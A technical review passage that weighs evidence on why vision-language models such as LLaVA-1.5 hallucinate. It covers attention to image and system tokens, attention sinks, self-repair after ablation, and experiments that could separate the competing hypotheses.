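The constant takes the least compute, since it needs only the unedited model's saved scores. The experimenter should choose its value on separate questions, then compare accuracy and paired accuracy at the matched yes-rate. But a single constant may not reproduce every kind of bias. *NaturalBench* (2024) reported that one threshold for the whole set worked much worse than a separate threshold for each group of related questions. The bias towards "yes" therefore probably varies between groups, and an edit could beat the constant merely by reducing that variation.

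A second measure avoids this difficulty. For each prompt in a pair, the experimenter subtracts the "no" score from the "yes" score, then checks whether the difference is larger for the prompt whose correct answer is "yes". Adding the same constant to both differences doesn't change the result, even if the constant varies from pair to pair. If redistribution raised the share of correctly ordered pairs, it would have improved discrimination within pairs.

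Scaling the head outputs tests the effect of the amplification that comes with renormalising. The scaling factor for each head and position should match how much redistribution lengthens the output vector. The scaled output still contains the system tokens' contribution, but removing only that contribution changed little in Chan and colleagues' tests.

If the system tokens hold 0.80 of a head's attention, all the other tokens together hold only 0.20, so no random set of them can match a full transfer. The comparison has to use a smaller amount, such as 0.10 from the system tokens against 0.10 from random image and text tokens, repeated over several random draws. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) set a good standard for such controls in GPT-2 small. It searched 5,000 sets of three attention heads for 16 that did as much damage when removed as the heads under study. The method's score for finding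 backup heads was 0.94 with the heads under study and about 0.40 with the matched sets, where 0.5 is chance.

Replacing the pictures with unrelated ones reveals gains that come from the wording of the questions or the balance of the answer key. Most answers on HallusionBench are "no", so a blind shift towards "no" would raise accuracy even with the wrong pictures. This test needs the original answer key because, judged by the new picture, nearly every question like "Is there a couch?" would have the answer "no", and better vision would lower the yes-rate, as a blind shift would.

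### Later layers can compensate for an edit

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. It occurred imperfectly for many heads, even heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or feed-forward layer to compensate for them.

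One reason is that the model normalises the vector at each position, dividing it by a measure of its size, before each step and before the final prediction. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that removing one contribution makes the vector smaller, so the division enlarges all the others. Suppose a vector has length 10 and an experimenter removes a part of length 3 at right angles to the rest. The remainder has length 9.54, and normalisation enlarges it by about 5%. So although zeroing attention after softmax has a gain of exactly one within the head, the gain can be slightly larger further on.

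Removing attention heads also changes what other components do. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and found that later reactions restored 0.97 logits (the units of the model's raw scores) of the correct answer's lead. Larger contributions from the remaining components supplied 0.51 logits of this. Some of the rest came from components that normally lower the correct answer's score and stopped doing so once the heads that favoured it were gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair is of this kind, with the deletion only lifting suppression already present in the intact model.

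Chan and colleagues' ablation is therefore weaker evidence that late attention to system tokens is redundant. The system tokens may have an effect that later layers make up for when it is removed. Seven layers still follow an edit in layer 25, and even in layer 32 the feed-forward network and final normalisation come after attention.

Bendre and colleagues found that late layers can undo much of an effect that builds up in earlier ones, though they studied a different intervention. They used the logit lens to compare "yes" and "no" scores in runs with clean and noisy pictures. On the questions where the model hallucinated, the difference between the runs grew by 18.2 logits in layers 13 to 19, then shrank by 14.6 in the remaining layers. Logit-lens scores from middle layers are only approximate, but an effect measured at layer 19 would clearly have predicted the answer poorly.

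An experimenter could test for compensation in LLaVA by recording the unedited model's normalisation factors and late feed-forward outputs, then reusing them while removing system attention. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reused the normalisation factors this way in GPT-2 small, and the backup heads became easier to identify, so rescaling had not created them. If the yes-rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B changed sharply with both sets of values held fixed, its late system attention would not be redundant.

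## Does hallucination come from too little attention to the image

The image-centric hypothesis assumes that models give the image less attention when they hallucinate, that attention to the image measures how much a model uses it, and that raising this attention reduces hallucination. The evidence on each assumption is mixed, and some of it comes from questions about small details rather than tests of hallucination.

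### Image attention in faithful and hallucinated answers

Before building Fox, Yu and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5 7B pays less attention to the image when it hallucinates. They took 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from the model and averaged the attention mass on the image across all layers and heads, first at the latest position alone and then over the last 32 text positions. Both times, the two distributions largely overlapped, and the hallucinated samples showed no statistically significant drop.

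Yu and colleagues call this a formal refutation of the idea that a general shortage of image attention causes hallucination. The result makes a large overall shortage in LLaVA-1.5 unlikely, but an average over 1,024 heads can hide a shortage in a few of them. If 20 heads each gave the image 0.30 less attention, the average would fall by only 0.006.

System attention seemed to separate hallucinated from faithful samples much better. Yu and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated sample scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.82 at the latest position and 0.76 over the last 32. However, they used a weighted average across heads. They weighted each head by how well its system attention separated the same 2,000 samples, and gave a negative weight to heads where more system attention went with faithful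 answers.

Weights fitted this way produce a high AUC even from noise. Suppose the 1,024 heads varied independently, with equal spread, and had nothing to do with hallucination. The two group means would still differ a little in every head by chance, and the weights would add up these differences:

$$d' = \sqrt{1024 \times \tfrac{2}{1000}} \approx 1.43, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.84$$

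Another result is harder to dismiss. Multiplying each head's system mass by the spread of its attention over the image, and keeping only the 32 most informative heads, gave an AUC of 0.82. The best 32 of 1,024 independent heads with no information about hallucination would reach about 0.67 by chance, and real heads are correlated, which lowers that figure. Some heads therefore probably behave differently when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates, though the score mixes system attention with how the model reads the image. The 0.82 itself means little without a test on new samples. For a fair comparison, an experimenter would fit weights for image attention and for system attention on half of the samples and test both on the other half.

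Other findings favour the premise. Tu and colleagues observed that image attention shrinks over the course of a description, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found the same over long chains of reasoning. Part of this decline occurs because each new word adds to the softmax denominator. If the words generated so far add a quarter to the denominator of the example head from earlier sections, its image mass falls from 0.05 to 0.04 and its system mass from 0.80 to 0.64, although the older tokens' scores are unchanged. Descriptions also contain more hallucinations as they get longer, so image attention and accuracy could fall together without one causing the other. Comparing faithful and hallucinated words at the same position in the answer would remove this problem.

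### The form of the question changes image attention

*Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that models attend less to the image when a question asks for "yes" or "no" or offers a list of options. The study used GPT-5.1 to rewrite about 10,000 questions from the GQA dataset so that each had an open, a yes/no and a multiple-choice version. It did the same with about 300 questions from V\*, a test of small details in high-resolution images.

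They measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a technique called attention rollout, which follows attention through all the layers instead of averaging it. For each layer, rollout mixes the matrix of attention weights $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the vector that each position carries forward, and then multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}$$

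Fan and colleagues also rescaled each layer to correct for the causal mask, then measured how much of each output token's total attention reached the image.

On the GQA questions, the part of the picture showing the relevant object received 19% of the attention with an open question, about 12% with a yes/no question and 13% with multiple choice. On V\*, the relative drop from the open form was roughly 50%. Attention to image sinks rose, and the rest spread more widely over the picture. Attention was similar across the three question forms in the early layers and diverged at around layers 12 to 22. The wording of the question had about three times as much effect as the appended instruction, such as "Answer with Yes or No".

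Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V also differed in accuracy between question forms, each getting more than 15% of the GQA questions wrong in a restricted form after answering the open form correctly. These failures were most common in tasks that involve several objects, such as counting and spatial relations. But Fan and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in the open form, some of them by luck, so some failures in the other forms were inevitable. Counting failures on the open form among questions answered correctly in the yes/no form would show how much of the inconsistency is specific to restricted questions.

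The attention gap could also arise because rollout starts from the tokens of the answer. An open answer such as "chair" names the object, while "yes" doesn't, and a model may attend to a chair more strongly while it writes the word. Fan and colleagues tested for causation by steering attention in the restricted forms back towards the open-question pattern, and concluded that misallocated attention is the main cause of the lost accuracy. They also trained a few extra prompt tokens to encourage that pattern, which improved results on several models and tests.

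This is the best recent support for the image-centric hypothesis, and it concerns the type of question that most tests of the yes-bias use. The evidence covers both how much attention the image gets and where in the image that attention goes. It compares different forms of a question rather than right and wrong answers to the same form.

### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

A model can attend to the relevant part of a picture and still answer wrongly, which suggests that attention doesn't measure how much the model uses what it attends to. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have marked the region that contains the answer. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the picture, while layers 16 to 26 or so concentrate on a few regions. In every model family tested,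 the deeper layers gave the marked region more attention than the rest of the picture even when the answer was wrong.

Some of these errors were refusals to answer questions that could be answered from the picture. In another case, the model was shown a Logitech product and named a "nano receiver" that wasn't in the picture, presumably because the two often appear together in text.

The finding is limited evidence against the image-centric hypothesis because it compares attention to two regions of the same picture. The marked region can receive more attention than the other region in every case and still receive less in wrong answers than in right ones. A model can also attend to a region without being able to make out what it shows. For example, it may attend to the correct line of a receipt but be unable to read the digits because the image encoder has blurred them.

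Liu and colleagues then used attention to edit the image. Their method, VEA, uses about 100 marked examples to find the 10% of layers that best locate the evidence. For each new question, it averages the attention in those layers into a map and smooths it. If a patch has more than ten times the attention of every neighbour, VEA replaces its value with the local average, which removes isolated sinks. It then darkens the low-attention areas of the image and runs the model again on the edited version.

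Darkening the background of the image raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models, on four tests of reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. Instructing the models to attend to the visual evidence raised it by only about 0.1 points. LLaVA-NeXT 7B gained the most, 11.1 points, but Liu and colleagues computed the attention maps for the LLaVA and InternVL models with Qwen2.5-VL, so this gain doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT had located the evidence itself. The Qwen and Gemma models used their own attention and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points, so they evidently had useful information about where to look that they did not fully use. The results don't show why, because darkening the background removes distractions and probably also increases attention to what remains.

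### Large attention weights with little effect

Zhang and colleagues measured what image sinks contribute to a head's output and tested whether models need them. They studied ten models on V\*, where the object the question is about covers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the marked object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. Seven of the ten models had strong image sinks, which held between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest. When the researchers replaced the question with a generic prompt, the late-layer sinks stayed mostly the same.

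Whether sinks form seems to depend largely on the language model. Sinks take 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different language model.

To remove the sinks, Zhang and colleagues changed their keys. Let $u$ be the direction of the text sink's key. The edit selects image tokens whose keys point strongly in this direction, after subtracting the average image key, and moves their component along $u$ to the median of all image keys:

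$$k'_j = k_j - \Big(k_j \cdot u - \operatorname*{median}_{m \in \text{img}}\,(k_m \cdot u)\Big)\,u$$

The edit leaves queries and values unchanged, so an edited token keeps its content and loses only its unusual pull on attention. It runs in every layer except those where more than 2% of the image tokens would qualify. The table's third column gives the length of the sinks' combined contribution divided by the length of the head's whole output. KL divergence measures how much the edit changed the probabilities of the first answer token, and is zero if they stayed the same.

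| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Length of sinks' contribution | Text sink's share of question attention | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.44 → 0.65 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.002 |
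| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | – | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | – | 0.44 → 0.44 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | – | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.132 |

In the first four models, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Their value vectors are short and point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's. Removing their contribution therefore barely changed the output's direction, and the models gave the same answer to 94% to 99% of the questions. The freed attention went back to the text sink, while attention to the marked object did not change. Even so, the most-attended image token was on the object in 16% to 72% of pictures after the edit, up from none before, because the sinks no longer outranked the object.

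Another test gave the same result. Partway through Qwen3-VL-8B's network, Zhang and colleagues discarded either half or three quarters of the image tokens, removing those that received the least attention. When they ranked the tokens by the original attention, the sinks survived, but when they ranked them by the cleaned attention and kept only a quarter, the sinks were discarded. Accuracy was 73% in every case.

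The percentages of output length understate the image sinks' share of the image's contribution, because the output also includes a large constant contribution from the text sink. But the unchanged answers are good evidence that the four models make almost no use of the image sinks on these questions.

In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, by contrast, the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and their contribution is at least as long as the whole output. This is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. In the smallest model, subtracting the sinks' contribution changed the output's direction almost completely. However, the key edit left most of Gemma-4's image sinks in place, so the changes in its answers don't show what removing them would do. The evidence that Gemma-4 uses these tokens comes mainly from the value vectors.

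The edit should have had little effect in the remaining three models, which have few or no strong sinks. It changed almost nothing in InternVL3-8B, but Qwen3-VL-2B lost 7 points on V\* and 13 to 14 on a similar test, HR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues traced the loss to an early layer in which the edit had created a new sink. When they applied the edit only after the first quarter of the layers, accuracy returned to normal.

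These results also affect the first premise, because image mass counts attention to sinks and to informative patches equally. Suppose that in a faithful answer a head puts 0.20 of its attention on the image, with 0.14 on sinks and 0.06 on informative patches. In a hallucinated answer it puts 0.12 on the image, with 0.06 on each. The image mass is 40% lower, but the informative patches receive the same attention. Attention to sinks could also hide a real shortage of attention to informative patches. The attention rollout that Fan and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it leaves out the value vectors.

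### Some image sinks carry meaning

Two studies report that image sinks contain useful information, which seems to conflict with these results. *To Sink or Not to Sink* traces some of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5 to the image encoder. The encoder produces unusually long vectors for about three to five patches per picture, and each of these patches receives about seven times as much attention in the language model as an ordinary patch. They have large values in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263, not in the two coordinates that Kang and colleagues used to identify sinks. The masking test by Kang and colleagues may therefore provide little evidence about these tokens.

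To see what the encoder sinks contain, the researchers stopped all tokens from reading the image tokens and passed each image token through the language model on its own. In 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the sinks tended to produce words for the main subject, while ordinary patches rarely did. They then tested the model on 600 questions, giving it either only the sinks or everything except the sinks. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions that need an overall view of a simple picture. It did better without the sinks on questions about local details in complex pictures.

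Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, trained simple classifiers on the vectors of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens to predict the number, size, colour and shape of objects in artificial scenes. Vectors from both encoder sinks and sinks that form in the language model worked better than the average of five random ordinary tokens, especially for counting. But five tokens are a weak comparison for a property of the whole scene, and an average over all ordinary tokens might have done much better.

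A token's vector can contain information that the heads don't pass on. The classifiers read the whole vector, but a head receives only the value vector computed from it. For the sinks in Zhang and colleagues' four models, this value vector has a very small norm. The studies also used different models, so their results can all be correct.

Choi and colleagues went on to change how much attention the encoder sinks and the remaining image tokens receive, one layer at a time. They multiplied the keys of the two groups by coefficients that add up to one, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0. For each group of four layers they reported the best of the eleven settings in the best layer:

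| Type of question in MMStar | Change in accuracy at the best setting (points) |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | +2.1 to +6.5 |
| Coarse perception | −4.3 to −1.9 |
| Logical reasoning | −0.9 to +7.1 |

The gains are biased upward because each is the best of 44 results on the test questions. The losses on coarse perception are more convincing because they remain even when the best result is chosen. But none of the settings leaves the model unedited, which would require both coefficients to be one. Setting both to 0.5 halves every image token's score, which also changes the balance between image and text. A coefficient of zero sets a token's score to zero rather than removing the token, and this increases the token's attention if its score was negative.

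A small trained network that set the coefficients for each question produced smaller gains. Used in layer 10 alone, it added 0.7 points on MMStar and 2.1 on CVBench, a test of counting, depth and spatial relations. With five layers combined, it added 1.6 and 3.1 points. The classifiers had shown sinks to be most informative about counts, but the network gave the encoder sinks a coefficient of only about 0.05 for counting questions, so tokens can evidently contain information about a question without being useful for answering it.

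For hallucination, this makes "more attention to the image" too vague to test. Attention to an encoder sink gives the model the gist of a scene, which may lead it to assume that a furnished room has a couch. Attention to ordinary patches is more likely to correct that assumption.

### When more image attention helps

Zhang and colleagues tested the third premise by moving the sinks' attention onto the rest of the image instead of letting it return to the text sink. They did this in every layer while the model processed the prompt, first in all heads and then only in heads with more than half their attention on the image. Attention to the marked object rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models with both versions of the edit, although the edit changed the output probabilities more than removing the sinks had.

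Total attention to the image stayed the same in this experiment, because all the redirected attention came from other image tokens. VAR raises the total because it also takes attention from the start token. The result counts most strongly against the view that these models fail because too much of their image attention goes to sinks. It is weaker evidence on whether they attend too little to the image as a whole. V\* also tests fine details rather than hallucination.

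On such details, the models gained more from an enlarged view than from more attention to the image. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues waited until a model became uncertain in its reasoning, then inserted an enlarged crop of the region it attended to most. Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and test, by 4.3 points on average. The Qwen3-VL models gained significantly on the largest pictures, which had been shrunk to about a third of their pixels, but not on V\*, where the whole picture already fitted. Shrinking had removed details from the image tokens, so redistributing attention could not have recovered them. Choosing the crop still required a usable attention map. With the original map, the crop missed the object in 78% of the V\* cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 10% after the sinks were removed.

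Boosting image attention has its clearest successes in free descriptions. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, compared PAI's boost in most layers with their own method, CAI, which boosts only in the last few layers and only when the model is uncertain. CAI compares the latest token's vector with each image token's vector at the bottom of the language model. It turns their cosine similarity into a number $w_j$ between 0 and 1 and edits the image scores much as PAI does:

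$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + w_j\,|s_{ij}|, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\cos(h_i,\, v_j)}}$$

Both methods can also subtract the output of a run without the image, as PAI does. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with and without this subtraction. The POPE questions here are about pictures from the A-OKVQA dataset, and the MME score covers four types of question.

| Method | POPE accuracy (%) | Descriptions with hallucinated objects (%) | MME score |
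|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.8 | 56.6 | 588 |
| PAI, attention edit only | 74.6 | 54.8 | 582 |
| CAI, attention edit only | 77.1 | 43.6 | 608 |
| PAI with subtraction | 75.8 | 54.0 | 603 |
| CAI with subtraction | 83.7 | 39.6 | 660 |

CAI's attention edit alone reduced hallucination in descriptions by 13 points, so selective boosting can work without the subtraction. PAI's attention edit had almost no effect here, although its inventors and Tu and colleagues reported large reductions for the full method. The comparison favored CAI, because Lei and colleagues searched for CAI's best settings but used PAI's defaults.

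They attribute CAI's success to boosting the relevant regions at the right moments. The timing probably matters more than the choice of regions. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, $w_j$ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, and cosines between 0 and 0.3 give values from 0.50 to 0.57. PAI uses 0.5 for every image token. Unless the similarities vary widely, the two methods boost the image in nearly the same way and differ mainly in which layers they change and when. Testing CAI with $w_j$ fixed at 0.5 would show how much the choice of regions adds.

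The uncertainty threshold is also low. Lei and colleagues got the best results with an entropy of 0.1. If they measured entropy in natural units, a choice between "yes" and "no" exceeds 0.1 when the likelier answer has a probability below about 98%. CAI therefore edits many fairly confident predictions but misses the most confident errors. In one of their examples, the model wrote "plane" for a picture without one, with entropy below the threshold. CAI could fail to correct a strong yes-bias for the same reason.

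The results on yes/no questions again depend on the baseline. With subtraction, CAI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the original adversarial part of POPE from 75.87% to 82.77%. That is only half a point above Chan and colleagues' unedited model, which beat CAI on the random and popular parts. The unedited rate for descriptions is also high at 56.6%, close to the 57.6% that Yu and colleagues found with random sampling and ten points above the rate in PAI's original tests. Lei and colleagues don't report how many real objects the model mentioned in its descriptions, so some of the improvement could come from shorter lists of objects.

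Boosting attention to the image should help more in descriptions than in one-word answers, because the words a model has already generated compete with the image for attention. By the middle of a description there are many such words, and a boost can offset some of that competition. When the model generates the first word of an answer, there are none.

### What the rival accounts predict

Three other accounts compete with the image-centric hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues designed Causal Route Gating around the idea that hallucination occurs when image and text push a head's output in opposite directions and the text has the stronger effect. Yu and colleagues attribute it to a few faulty heads that stop using the image when the model makes its decision. The system-mediated hypothesis holds that excess attention to system tokens leaves too little for both image and text.

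A simple model makes the differences clearer. Take a question whose correct answer is "no", and let $\ell$ be the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Suppose an experimenter multiplies the image's contribution in the late layers by $g_{\text{img}}$ and the text's by $g_{\text{txt}}$, and that the score responds in a straight line:

$$\ell = g_{\text{img}}\,a + g_{\text{txt}}\,b + c$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the image, $b$ is the effect of the text, and $c$ is everything else, including the system tokens' contribution and what earlier layers stored at the last position. In the unedited model, both gains are one, and the model wrongly answers "yes" if the sum is positive.

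With $c = 0$, the image-centric and competition accounts describe the same situation. If $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$, the image has too little influence or, equivalently, the text has too much. Tripling the image's contribution gives a total of −0.5 and dividing the text's by three gives −0.17, so the answer becomes "no" either way. The success of a method that weakens text therefore doesn't refute the image-centric hypothesis. Attention weights alone can't separate the two accounts. An experimenter would have to compare faithful and hallucinated answers to see whether $a$ is weaker or $b$ is stronger in the hallucinated ones.

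Under the system-mediated hypothesis, the values might instead be $a = -0.5$, $b = -0.5$ and $c = 1.5$. Image and text both push towards the correct answer but are too weak to overcome a default of "yes". Tripling the text's contribution gives −0.5 and corrects the error, whereas in the previous example it would give 2.5 and make the error worse. Editing the text therefore distinguishes the accounts better than editing the image, since a strong enough image boost can help under every account.

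| Edit, on questions wrongly answered "yes" | Image-centric | Competition between routes | Faulty heads | System-mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the image's contribution | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors if the boost outweighs the faulty heads | Fewer errors |
| Enlarge the text's contribution | Little change | More errors | Depends on which heads the edit includes | Fewer errors |
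| Shrink the text's contribution | Little change | Fewer errors | Fewer errors if the edit includes the faulty heads | More errors |
| Suppress chosen heads instead of random ones | Little difference | Better if the chosen heads have conflicting routes | Much better | Better if the chosen heads have more system attention |

None of the accounts fits all the results. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, moving late system attention to the text improved accuracy on most test sets, as the system-mediated hypothesis predicts. But removing the text's late attention altogether also improved accuracy slightly on most of them, and the hypothesis does not predict this. Weakening text in the middle layers helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, as competition between routes predicts. The effect $b$ may well have different signs in different heads and layers, because text tokens contain both the wording of the question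 and information from the picture.

The faulty-heads account has weaker support than its name suggests. For LLaVA-1.5, Fox suppresses 45% of the heads in each of twelve layers, about 180 in all, so the set isn't very sparse. Yu and colleagues also describe system tokens as the anchor of language priors, the expectations a model has learned from text. This is hard to take literally, because the system tokens' value vectors are the same for every picture and question. A head that attends only to them can't supply the expectation that dining rooms tend to have couches. It could add a constant push towards "yes" or leave the expectation uncorrected, but the expectation itself must come from elsewhere, such as the question tokens or the feed-forward networks.

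Many test pairs also show the model the same picture with two different captions. The image tokens come before the caption, so their value vectors are identical in both prompts, and only the attention weights on them can differ. If a head attends to the same patches both times, boosting attention to the image adds the same vector to both answers and can't help distinguish the captions. The text tokens already combine information from the picture and the caption. This could explain why extra text attention did more than extra image attention for LLaVA-1.5 7B on such pairs, even if the information it amplified came from the image.

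Paired questions also offer a way to test the accounts without interference from the yes-bias. If $c$ is the same for both questions in a pair, it cancels when we subtract the score of the "no" question from that of the "yes" question:

$$\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}} = g_{\text{img}}\,(a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}) + g_{\text{txt}}\,(b_{\text{yes}} - b_{\text{no}})$$

An experimenter could raise each gain separately, by the same factor and in the same heads, and record how this difference changes. If only the image gain widens it, the image-centric hypothesis is right about that model and type of question. If both gains widen it, image and text are both too weak, and the system-mediated hypothesis is right. If raising the text gain narrows the difference, the text is competing with the image. Repeating the measurement for one head at a time, on a few hundred pairs, would show whether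 a small group of heads is responsible.
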